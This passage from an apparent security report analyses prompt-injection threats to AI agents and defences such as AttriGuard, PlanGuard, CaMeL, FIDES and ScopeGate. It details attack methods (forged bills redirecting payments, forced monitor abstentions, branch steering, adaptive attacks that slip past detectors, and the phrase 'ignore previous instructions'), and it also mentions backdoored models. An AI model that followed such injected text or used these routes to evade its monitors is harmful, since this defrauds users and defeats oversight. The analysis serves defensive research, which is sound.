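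The choice of which asset to protect also determines what remains exposed. ConfGuard protects only the urgency of a work order. Injections that changed a part number, a technician or a date succeeded 16% of the time with ConfGuard, compared with 18% with the defensive prompt alone. Adding the monitor that tracks the origin of data reduced their success rate to zero. Arunkumar and colleagues anticipate the objection that they defined the threat to fit the defence. They answer that these errors cost roughly $100 to $2,000 each and can be corrected at the next visit, whereas a suppressed repair can destroy the machine. That seems a sound way to rank assets, provided the operator uses its own costs.

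### Availability, and the defences that reduce it

If a monitor blocks or escalates uncertain cases, attackers can stop the agent's work just by creating uncertainty. The threat model for an agent with such a monitor has to include availability among the assets at risk, even if the original agent didn't have this weakness.

ConfGuard, which monitors estimates of a machine's remaining life, shows how large the effect can be. Remaining life should never rise, and should fall by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. ConfGuard compares each new estimate with the recent ones it accepted, and if the new one departs too far from this pattern, it abstains and passes the decision to a human maintenance planner. It abstained on 2.7% of readings in clean data. Because an attacker who cannot change a decision may still want to force an abstention, Arunkumar and colleagues also tested attacks with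 that goal. A sensor alteration designed to trigger the monitor forced abstention on 96.1% of queries, and on 98.8% when the monitor used a shorter history of accepted estimates.

If each escalation costs $45, the price of half an hour of a planner's time, forced abstention costs about $43 per decision, compared with $6.90 in clean operation. A combined text and sensor attack costs $587 per decision when the agent has only a defensive prompt. An operator who expects at most 5% of clean readings to escalate will also notice the 96% escalation rate that forced abstention causes.

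Even so, $43 is probably too low for a sustained attack, because it covers only labour. Planners working through hundreds of false alarms may not reach a failing machine in time, and the operator then pays for the failure as well. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when escalations become unusually frequent and limiting escalations per machine, but they tested neither. A limit also leaves open what to do with the next doubtful decision, since letting it through removes the protection and holding it back gives the attacker the stoppage they wanted.

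Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found the same dilemma in guardrails that use a language model to reason about each action before allowing it. Planted text made these guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In a system of several cooperating agents, one check took more than twelve minutes in the worst case, 148 times the normal delay, while the average slowdown ranged from 1.6 to about 10 times, depending on where the text entered. Agents that shared the guardrail but had read nothing malicious waited around two minutes. Capping the guardrail's tokens did not solve the problem. If the system allows actions when the guardrail reaches the cap, unsafe ones can get through, and if it blocks them, legitimate users lose the service.

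Zhu and Wang's checker allows a change of plan only if it can establish that the new plan stays within the task the user approved. It returns "Indeterminate" when it cannot decide and "Reauthorize" when the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last approval, and both results block consequential actions. Zhu and Wang state that denial of service remains possible, and their proofs do not show that the agent will ever finish. An attacker who can keep changing a relevant fact could presumably keep the agent suspended. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* also does not cover availability, because it judges a system against a reference design that may itself refuse service.

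Whether to block an action depends on how much harm a delay would do. Paying a bill late usually means a small fee, while a misdirected payment can lose the whole sum, so a payment agent should normally stop when in doubt. When a machine is close to failure, a delay may do more harm than a wrong action.

Spending limits involve a similar trade-off. Chen and colleagues built a gateway that calculates the most tokens each model call could use and reserves that amount from a fixed total before the call starts. It then charges the actual usage and returns the rest, so total spending cannot exceed the limit. Against oversized tool outputs, the gateway cut token use by 77% at the largest size and lowered the success rate by only 3 percentage points. It worked less well against an attack that repeatedly filled the agent's context with junk. At the highest intensity, consumption fell from 274,700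 tokens to 212,800, but the agent completed only 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without the defence. Even with a spending limit, an attacker may still be able to use up the budget before the agent finishes its work.

Removing the limits would not restore availability either. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how ordinary inputs such as documents and support tickets can send an agent into an endless loop when limits on retries or running time are missing or ineffective.

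## Leverage: how an attacker influences the planner

Leverage is the influence an attacker has over the planner's choices. Text that an attacker gets in front of an agent can damage an asset only by changing what the planner does. One attacker may be able to make the planner call any of its tools, while another can only change the amount of a payment the user already wanted. Papers mostly call this influence "capability" or "control", but both words have other meanings in security. Hardy's capabilities are tokens that grant access to a file, and a control is any safeguard.

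Leverage is easy to confuse with assets, privileges and vulnerabilities. For the bill-paying agent, the money is the asset, and permission to send payments is a privilege. The vulnerability is that the planner cannot reliably tell a bill's instructions from the user's. The leverage is what a bill's sender can make the agent do by exploiting that vulnerability, which might be sending a payment to any account or only including an odd phrase in its closing message.

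Attackers need no privileges of their own because, as a sponsored article in SC Media points out, the agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges. Checking the agent's credentials therefore can't show whether an attacker influenced a payment call, since the call carries the same credential either way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized.

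### Channel, reach, knowledge and attempts

A threat model should describe an attacker's leverage by stating which channel the attacker writes to, how far the influence reaches, what the attacker knows about the defence, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The channel determines who can attack and when.

| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, anyone who can post there, and advertisers |
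| Mail | Anyone who knows the address |
| Tool result | Whoever supplies the data that the tool returns |
| Tool description | The tool's publisher |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent once saved |
| Skill (a reusable set of instructions) | The skill's author |
| Another agent | Anyone who can influence that agent |

An attacker can plant a false memory or a malicious skill long before the session in which the harm occurs. The tests in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) start with the memory already stored or the skill already installed, so they do not show how hard it is to plant either one. A team that relies on such results has to find out separately who can write to its agent's memory.

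Ruan and colleagues tested HARD, a defence in which a language model revises the safeguards after each failure, against an attacker who controlled one channel at a time. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time through the user's own request, 10.2% through a skill, 6.7% through memory and 1.0% through content that the agent read while working. The channel may not explain the whole gap, because the tests of malicious user requests included tasks from an additional dataset. Still, someone who saw only the 1.0% figure would badly misjudge the defence. Sakib and colleagues found similar differences between tool outputs and tool descriptions.

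Evidence on attacks through other agents is more limited. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes systems in which one stage accepts the previous stage's output as authorized without checking it. Its tests used text-only sessions with no tools connected, so they show how a false instruction could spread between agents but not how often it would cause an unauthorized action.

Reach is the part of the planner's behaviour that the attacker can change. An attacker with the greatest reach chooses which tool the agent calls. One with less reach can change an argument, such as the account number in a payment, or decide which branch of an existing plan the agent follows. Some attackers can affect only the wording of the agent's answer. This can still harm a user who acts on the answer, but many defences, including the one described next, leave it out of scope.

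In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define two extremes of attacker knowledge. Their "realistic" attacker does not know the agent's design, its defence or the user's task, and cannot watch the agent run, so they have to write text that works on many systems. Their "adaptive" attacker knows all of this and sees every run, including how the defence reacts. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker between these extremes, who knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict its plan. They argue that this is plausible because each website supports a limited number of tasks, and its owner may have statistics on what visitors do there.

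An attacker's leverage depends on the number of attempts, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed, and on feedback. Someone who mails a hundred forged bills learns which one worked when the money arrives, but can't tell where the other ninety-nine failed. The adaptive attacker can see that the planner wrote the payment call and that a monitor blocked it, and can then try to get past the monitor.

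### Control-flow and data-flow attacks

He and colleagues give a formal model of an agent that makes these distinctions more exact. At step t, the planner's context is

Hₜ = (Tᵤ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Here Tᵤ is the user's task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions, and the O's are observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The planner is a policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the context. The agent draws its next action from it:

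Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ)

An action may contain text and a set of tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments. Running the calls produces a new observation Oₜ, which becomes part of the context for the next step. The run ends when the planner makes no more calls.

The attacker in this model can only put text into what a tool returns, and cannot change the user's task, the system prompt or the language model. The added text replaces the observation Oₜ with an injected observation O′ₜ. The next context becomes H′ₜ₊₁, and the agent draws its next action from π(· | H′ₜ₊₁). The policy π is the same as before, but the probabilities of the possible actions have changed, and this change is the attacker's leverage.

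An attacker can have a great deal of leverage over the planner and still fail. In Mellafe Zuvic's trials, for example, a gate blocked every fraudulent payout that the models attempted. An attack succeeds if the complete run carries out the attacker's malicious task Tₘ, in which case a predicate Φ (a yes-or-no test) equals 1. In practice, Φ is a program that checks for the necessary tool calls and, where possible, inspects the final state of the environment.

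The model distinguishes two kinds of attack by comparing the tools needed for the malicious task, Tₘ, with those needed for the user's task, Tᵤ. In a control-flow attack, Tₘ needs a tool that Tᵤ does not. In a data-flow attack, the tools for Tᵤ are enough, and the attacker changes the arguments of calls that the agent has good reason to make. The same injected text can fall into either class, depending on the user's task. Suppose a message tells the agent to send money to the attacker's account. If the user asked for a summary of the day's mail, this is a control-flow attack, because summarizing requires no payment tool. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, it can be a data-flow attack.

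Removing tools stops the attack only in the first situation. An operator can withhold the payment tool from an agent that summarizes mail, so the planner cannot send money, whatever the message contains. Withholding it from the agent that pays bills would also prevent the legitimate payment. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap between the tools needed for the task and those needed for the attack in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. A defence against data-flow attacks therefore has to examine the arguments of tool calls.

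*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) calls the two kinds function hijacking and argument hijacking. In its example of argument hijacking, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and the agent deletes a system directory instead.

An extra payment to the attacker, made after the correct payment, fits neither description neatly. It needs no new tool, so a tool filter does not block it, but it adds a call that the user's task did not require. A threat model should specify whether its security goal covers extra calls to permitted tools.

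### Detecting leverage by rerunning the step

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built on this model, tries to measure leverage directly. It tests whether the planner would still make a particular call if the outside text supplied the same information but could no longer act as an instruction. Many other defences look for text that resembles an attack.

The ideal measure compares two probabilities for a proposed call c. Let p(c) be its probability in the actual context, and p⁰(c) its probability in a context whose observations still inform the planner but no longer steer it. He and colleagues define the control effect of the observations as

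CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

If a payment has a probability of 0.90 in the actual context and 0.85 in the other, the control effect is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms), and the user's request accounts for nearly all the decision. If the second probability is 0.01, the effect is 4.5, and the planner is making the payment because of instructions in the outside text.

AttriGuard cannot calculate this exactly. Commercial models often do not reveal the probabilities, and nobody has a perfect way to remove instructions while keeping information. It therefore approximates the comparison at each step:

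1. The planner reads the full context and proposes one or more tool calls. AttriGuard holds them back.
2. A language model rewrites the latest observation in weaker terms. It turns structured data such as `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` into ordinary sentences, and it turns "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims of necessity. If the text insists that the task cannot be finished without paying A, the rewritten version reports only a claim that such a payment has some bearing on the task.
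3. The same planner reads a second context, which contains the user's task, the actual past actions and the weakened observations. It proposes its calls again.
4. AttriGuard looks for each original call among the new ones. A call fails if the new list does not include its tool. It survives if the list includes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call is still consistent with the user's task.
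5. The agent runs the calls that survive. For the others, the planner receives an empty result and a warning to concentrate on the user's task.

The third step reuses the actual past actions because two runs of the same agent can diverge for harmless reasons, and AttriGuard would wrongly flag the difference as an attack. The agent also still works from the original observations, since rewriting can remove details needed for the arguments. When He and colleagues ran a GPT-4.1-mini agent on weakened text alone, it completed 62% of its tasks with no attack present, compared with 71% under the normal procedure.

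For example, the injected bill from the start of the report tells the assistant to transfer the whole balance before paying. In the weakened version, the bill merely states that someone should transfer the balance. A planner asked to pay the bill will probably propose only the payment, so AttriGuard blocks the transfer and allows the payment.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 882 of AgentDojo's security cases, using four fixed styles of attack. Without a defence, attacks that used well-known formulas such as "ignore previous instructions" succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 1% of cases or fewer, but those that posed as a message from the user succeeded in 33%. With AttriGuard, none of the four styles ever succeeded on Gemini or Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard increased the average run time on Gemini from 11 to 32 seconds.

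They also tested an adaptive attacker on a random sample of 61 cases. The attacker had a description of the defence, saw which calls it blocked, and could make 200 attempts per case. It used a program that kept rewriting the most promising texts. The table gives the results on Gemini.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor, which has a language model delete injected instructions | 0% | 29.5% |
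| PIGuard, a classifier | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MELON, another detector | 0% | 82.0% |

The ranking is fairly convincing, but the 6.6% is only four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. AttriGuard also ran at its stricter setting in this test but at its normal setting in the test of fixed attacks. On Llama, its adaptive rate was 9.8%, compared with 24.6% for the best of the other defences tested there.

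The successful attacks all had the same goal, to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker's program replaced the command with a hint that more detailed information was available at that address. Visiting the site then looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so the call survived the second run. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard. He et al. conclude that the remaining attacks depend on an overlap between the attacker's goal and the user's, rather than on repeated attempts. The success rate would therefore probably be higher on a benchmark with more goals of this kind.

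The test detects influence from instructions but not from false information. The forged bill discussed under assets only states the attacker's account number, so it contains no instruction for AttriGuard to weaken. The planner would propose the same payment in both runs, and the payment would go through. He et al. exclude cases where the user has let outside text fully determine an argument that the attacker wants to control, and they acknowledge that AttriGuard offers no proof of security.

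The test can also block legitimate work. Each call must pass the test, so in a long task harmless differences between the two runs have more chances to cause a rejection. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which need up to 18 calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20% with no attack present. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful call instead of blocking it.

### What an attacker can still do to an isolated planner

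A more drastic approach is to keep outside text away from the planner. PlanGuard adds a second planner that receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the calls the task should require, with their arguments. The ordinary agent then does the task, reading outside text as usual, and PlanGuard compares each of its calls with the list. An exact match passes, and a call to an unlisted tool fails. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, a language model classifies the difference as harmless or not. Writing "lastweek" in place of "last_week", for example, is harmless.

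Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, which made it easier to attack. Without PlanGuard, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded. With it, none did, and it raised false alarms in 1.49% of harmless cases. When they removed the language model that reviews the arguments, PlanGuard still blocked every attack but raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other.

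The zero is good evidence against function hijacking and much weaker evidence against argument hijacking. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers', so most of its attacks presumably call a tool that the isolated planner never listed. Gong and Deng also didn't test an adaptive attacker. They argue that an attacker would struggle to fool the reviewing model through a tool's arguments, because fields such as dates and currencies reject extra text. That seems right for dates, but an email body or a payment's reference line accepts almost any text.

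Gong and Deng also acknowledge a limitation that affects the bill-paying agent. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated planner can determine that the task requires a payment, but not the right account or amount, which appear only in the email. The reviewing model therefore has no independent values to compare the arguments with. As future work, they propose using fixed rules to extract the details from the email. This would stop the agent from misreading a genuine bill, but the rules would also extract the attacker's account number from a forged one.

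The published procedure also appears to allow repeated calls, because it approves any call that matches an entry on the list and does not record how many times the agent has used that entry. If an attacker persuaded the agent to make a correct payment twice, the procedure would apparently approve both payments.

CaMeL, a design associated with Google DeepMind, isolates the planner more strictly. The planner writes the complete plan as a program before the agent reads anything, and other software executes it. A separate model reads the outside content and can only fill in the program's missing values, so injected text cannot add a step. Foerster and colleagues adapted this design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, then examined what leverage an attacker still had.

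Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker who deceives the model that looks at the screen can choose among the branches of the plan, which they call branch steering. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to include branches for what might be there, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears or opening the browser if it is not open. Their plans contained an average of 39.7 branches, 24.2 of which depended on what a model reported while the plan was running. CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged 3.7 branches, 1.9 of which depended on such reports.

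Their simplest attack uses an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The plan calls the vision model to find the notice, but the model returns the advertisement's position. The agent clicks there and lands on the attacker's site, having taken only actions that were in the plan. The attack succeeds when there is no additional defence, and it works best when the plan handles cookie notices in the usual way. An attacker can predict this routine even though complete plans for the same task rarely match.

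Foerster and colleagues then tried two checks. In the first, a second model compared the vision model's answer with the browser's description of the page, which labels ordinary banners as advertisements. It caught 6 out of 10 attacks and raised a false alarm on 4 out of 17 harmless tasks. But advertisers who can supply their own web code can replace the label. The second check, which added a different vision model's reading of the screen, caught 5 out of 10 attacks that used such advertisements, with false alarms on 3 out of 17 tasks. The samples are small, but neither check was close to reliable.

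Another attack altered the pixels of a banner on a medical website. The vision model then selected a link to a particular drug instead of the database of natural products that the plan had asked for, and its output described the drug as a natural product. The additional checks did not flag the click. The attack was demonstrated on one page against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model whose internal calculations the attacker could use to design the pixels. This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

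Isolation still limits the attacker considerably. Foerster and colleagues list what the user's plan must already contain for each goal:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | What the attacker must falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the agent to a malicious site | A search for something common, such as a cookie notice | One answer from the vision model |
| Make the user's task fail | A search for something on the screen | One answer |
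| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that makes a transfer or submits a form | At least two answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirmation button |
| Send out private data | A step that reads data, followed by one that sends it | Both steps |
| Perform an action that is not in the plan | Nothing would suffice | Impossible |

The transfer also requires the user to be logged in at that moment, which the attacker cannot see directly. These results are for the design without CaMeL's optional rules on what data may go where. Foerster and colleagues left the rules out because the same click can close a window or confirm a payment, so a rule about clicks has little to check. A payment tool with a named recipient field is easier to protect.

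### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Analysing leverage in this detail takes time, and many teams want a quick way to tell whether an agent needs the full analysis. Two popular tests do this by counting the agent's abilities, which shows roughly whether an attacker has a channel to the planner and whether the planner can reach something valuable.

The first test, which EchoLeak has already illustrated, comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Untrusted content is the attacker's channel, private data is the asset, and external communication is how the data gets out.

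The test suits cases like the attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in 2025 on Google's programming tool Antigravity. Willison reports that the attackers hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The tool's Gemini model read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. As with EchoLeak, removing any one of the three abilities would have prevented the theft.

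An agent that passes Willison's test can still cause harms other than disclosure, as the redirected bill payment showed earlier. The maintenance agent that Arunkumar and colleagues studied could pass if it had no external communication, and text planted in a manual could still make it cancel a repair. Willison's post is about data theft, so leaving out these harms isn't a mistake, but a team could easily assume that a pass rules them out.

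Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The rule is right to restrict this assistant, because a stranger's message could make it forward private mail.

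Because the rule applies "within a session", it leaves a gap for agents with memory. Suppose an agent reads public web pages in one session and saves notes, which gives it properties A and C. In a later session it reads no outside content but can access the user's accounts and make payments, which gives it B and C. Each session passes the rule. But if an attacker used a web page to plant a false instruction in the notes, they now have leverage over an agent that can make payments. Ruan and colleagues tested this memory attack. A team can close the gap by treating a saved note as untrustworthy input whenever outside text could have influenced it.

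The safety of combining A and C is doubtful even within one session. The diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (November 2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe". Consider an agent that reads public comments and edits a public wiki. It has no private data, but a malicious comment could still make it delete every page. A defender of the rule could answer that the wiki is a "sensitive system", which would give the agent property B as well. That reading resolves the counterexample, but it also means that nearly every agent able to change something valuable has both B and C. Under the rule, such an agent should not read strangers' text without supervision, which is sound advice but leaves few useful agents within the limit.

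Published criticism focuses on this loss of usefulness. The SC Media article argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and act on it, so the most useful agents will have all three properties. It adds that pilot projects have failed because the restrictions left the agents ineffective. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but objects that relying on human approval shifts the burden to users, who are known to handle it badly. Meta's provision for supervision answers the complaint about lost usefulness only to the extent that people read what they approve.

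Both tests also leave out how much damage an attacker could do through the agent. A bill-paying agent that can send money to any account has all three of Meta's properties, and so does one that can pay only five suppliers on a fixed list. The rule therefore requires supervision for both. A forged bill could make the first agent send all the money in its account to the attacker, but at worst it could make the second overpay one of the five suppliers.

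## Trust boundaries and the assumptions behind them

A fixed list of five suppliers limits the damage only if the attacker cannot edit the list and the payment software checks it. Both conditions are trust assumptions, meaning that the security claim depends on them but does not establish them. Every trust boundary depends on such assumptions, because the designer adds checks for what crosses the boundary and trusts what is already inside. For an agent, the most important choice is whether to place the planner inside or outside the boundary.

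### Three places to put the planner

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as trusted and only the content it reads as suspect. Mellafe Zuvic's payment gate treats the model as an untrusted parser inside a trusted application. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) treats the entire process in which the agent runs as untrusted.

| Design | Trusted | Untrusted | Attacks assumed away |
|---|---|---|---|
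| AgentArmor | The model and the tools | Content the agent reads | Backdoored models; tools that lie about their output |
| ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gate | The application's code, its tools and the operator's policy | The model and the content it reads | Changes to the code, the tools or the policy |
| Parallax | A separate engine that checks and runs every action | The agent's process and any agents it starts | Tampering with the engine or its host machine |

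In AgentArmor, a "trusted" model is one assumed to have no backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to make it misbehave. Wang and colleagues still expect the model to fall for injections. Assuming there is no backdoor lets them use the model's written reasoning as evidence. AgentArmor records a run's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, and builds a graph of what each call depended on. If the agent downloads some code, for example, an analyser infers whether the user's request or a file the agent had read led to the download. Rules then check whether data from that source may influence that action. On AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate to 3% and reduced task completion by about 1%. A backdoored model could presumably write innocent-looking reasoning for a harmful call, which would make the graph wrong.

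Mellafe Zuvic treats the model's output as a proposed call that carries no authority of its own, whatever caused it. A backdoor and a forged bill can both produce the same request to change a payout account, and the gate treats the two requests identically. His figures support leaving the model outside the trust boundary, because an operator who relied on the model for security could lose that security by switching to a cheaper one. In a test of 27 models, the 15 flagship models attempted unauthorized calls 18.9% of the time on average, and 12 cheaper models did so 60.3% of the time.

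But the gate has less information than AgentArmor. It receives the call and the operator's policy, so it can refuse a payment to an unlisted account, but it cannot check whether the user wanted this payment to a listed account today.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers may assume that the framework they build on already draws this boundary. None of the three packages that Mellafe Zuvic examined does so by default. He read specific versions of their public code to see what happens between the model's request and the tool's execution.

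In LangChain, a parser extracts a tool name and an input from the model's output, and a dispatcher runs the tool with that name. The code often checks that the input has the right form, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check. Developers can attach callbacks to observe the call, but these do not reliably stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's values. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the access key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

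Mellafe Zuvic did not attack any live service and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in the formal sense. He could not examine Stripe's remote server, which may run its own checks.

ScopeGate, his remedy, asks of each call:

1. Does the policy list this tool?
2. Are the restricted arguments, such as the destination account, among the permitted values?
3. Is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling?
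4. Does the call have an idempotency key, which prevents the same operation from running twice, if the policy requires one?

ScopeGate refuses a call if any of its checks fails or an error occurs. It refused all 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic had designed to get past it. He then let another model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the model why each call had failed. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Forty rounds gives an attacker few attempts, and he does not present the results as proof.

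### Distrusting the whole agent process

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate as part of the same application as the agent, so it offers no protection if an attacker runs code there and alters the gate. Fokou's design limits what such an attacker can do by running the agent in a process with no access to files, the network or a command line. The agent can only send proposed actions to a separate engine, which checks each one and carries out those that pass. An attacker who takes over the agent completely can still only make proposals.

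The engine checks a proposal in up to four stages. It first applies fixed rules, which settle most cases, then uses pattern matching and a small trained classifier on the rest. A separate language model reviews the doubtful cases, up to a default limit of 100 a day, and a person decides whatever is left. Before a destructive action, the engine also saves the current state so that someone can restore it, but this can't reverse a payment or recall an email already sent.

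Fokou tested the engine by sending it harmful actions directly, so the results do not depend on whether a particular model would follow an injected instruction. With the default settings, the engine blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and no harmless actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 attacks. Fokou wrote the test cases himself, so the results are weak evidence of how the engine would handle attacks he did not think of.

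The design's strict treatment of the agent can obscure two weaknesses. The trusted engine contains a classifier and sometimes uses a language model, and an attacker can influence the input to both. Fokou argues that a text that fools one stage is unlikely to fool the others, which is plausible but again an assumption. The engine also has no access to the conversation, which protects it from manipulation there but means it cannot check whether the user asked for the payment it is examining.

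OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which assumed isolation failed and the agents themselves were the source of the threat. The case counts against some designers' view that distrusting the whole agent is excessive when the model comes from a reputable company.

### Boundaries that move during a run

A diagram with fixed trust boundaries doesn't show that the trust a component deserves can change while an agent runs. Once the bill-paying agent has opened the bill, its context contains a stranger's text, so the planner deserves less trust than before.

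Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model handles this with two rules, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. First, a program that reads data of lower integrity drops to the level of that data. Second, a program may not write to anything above its own level. When the bill-paying agent opens the bill, its planner drops to the bill's level and may no longer authorize a payment. Both rules are necessary because the first only marks the planner as contaminated, and the second blocks the payment.

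*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft that uses this idea. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or the set of people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Text that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. FIDES cannot determine which parts of the context a model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of the whole context.

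Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two checks. Write ℓ₀ for the integrity label of the call itself, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ for the labels of its arguments, and ⊔ for the operation that combines labels. A consequential action may proceed only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

which means that neither the decision to make the call nor any of its arguments came from untrusted data. For confidentiality, let R be the people who will receive an argument and S the people allowed to read it. The call may proceed only if R ⊆ S, so that everyone who receives the data has permission to read it. The confidentiality check alone does not prevent an injection. An attacker could still make the agent message Ben, but only with data that Ben was already allowed to see.

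#### A short trace

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their three latest emails and send the summary to Ana on Slack. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's mail to an outside address. The table, adapted from an example by Costa and colleagues, compares FIDES with a basic planner that tracks integrity labels.

| Step | Basic planner with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
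| The request arrives | The context is trusted | The context is trusted |
| The agent reads the emails | Their text enters the context, which becomes untrusted | FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted |
| The agent summarizes them | The planner writes the summary | A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary into another variable |
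| The agent sends the message | The call, the recipient and the text are all untrusted, so the check blocks the message | The call and the recipient are trusted, and only the text is untrusted |

The labels stop the basic planner from following instructions in the malicious email, but they also stop it from doing what the user asked. FIDES can send the message to Ana if its policy makes an exception to the strict check for untrusted text in the message body. The attacker cannot change the recipient, but the summary may contain whatever the malicious email caused the second model to write.

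The confidentiality check could still block the message if the user is the only person allowed to read the emails. Costa and colleagues let an operator apply the integrity check alone, reasoning that a decision made in a trusted context reflects what the user intended.

Separating the planner from outside text in this way is known as the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the pattern's purpose as keeping the planner's context untainted, so that the labels restrict the planner's actions less.

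#### Letting a little untrusted data through

The bill-paying agent is a harder case because the account number is in the bill. If FIDES hides the bill in a variable, the payment's destination is untrusted, so the check blocks the payment.

FIDES partly addresses this problem. The planner can ask the second model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The label then records how much information the answer can carry, and a policy may accept an untrusted answer if it can carry only a little. For example, the agent could ask which of the five approved suppliers sent the bill, then look up that supplier's account itself. A forged bill could still make the agent choose the wrong supplier, but it could not introduce a new account. The payment amount would still need a separate limit.

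With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks turned off, practical attacks worked against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. With GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same checks. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, it completed 16% more.

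FIDES also allows information to leak through the agent's choices. If an agent posts a public comment only when a private file mentions redundancies, the comment reveals that the file mentions them, even if its text is harmless. Preventing this would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

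### Labels that start out wrong or disappear

Label checks work only if the labels are right. FIDES assumes that they are, and that the users, the model and the tool descriptions are honest. Stating such conditions openly, as PlanTERS does with its seven deployment assumptions, lets readers test them one at a time.

Most designs trust whatever the user writes. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that a user can be tricked into pasting in untrusted text. If a supplier emails "please give this to your assistant" and the user does so, the system labels the supplier's instructions as the user's own, and every later check relies on that false label even if the check itself works correctly. An interface could mark pasted text as untrusted, but users also paste in account numbers they want to pay, and the agent would have to ask about each one.

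Data can also arrive without a label. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer adds a tool that reads customer records and forgets the label, text written by a customer can authorize actions, and the agent can send the records anywhere. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless something explicitly permits it, suggests treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private instead. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that default. It would block some legitimate work until the developer added the label, but the developer would notice the mistake at once.

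A correct label or approval may also be passed on incorrectly from one component to the next. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a gateway that approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter then has to turn that name into a bank account number, and a faulty or compromised adapter inserts the attacker's number. The adapter signs its output, so the last component finds a valid signature and an allowed operation. The signature shows who produced the account number but not that the number belongs to merchant 9.

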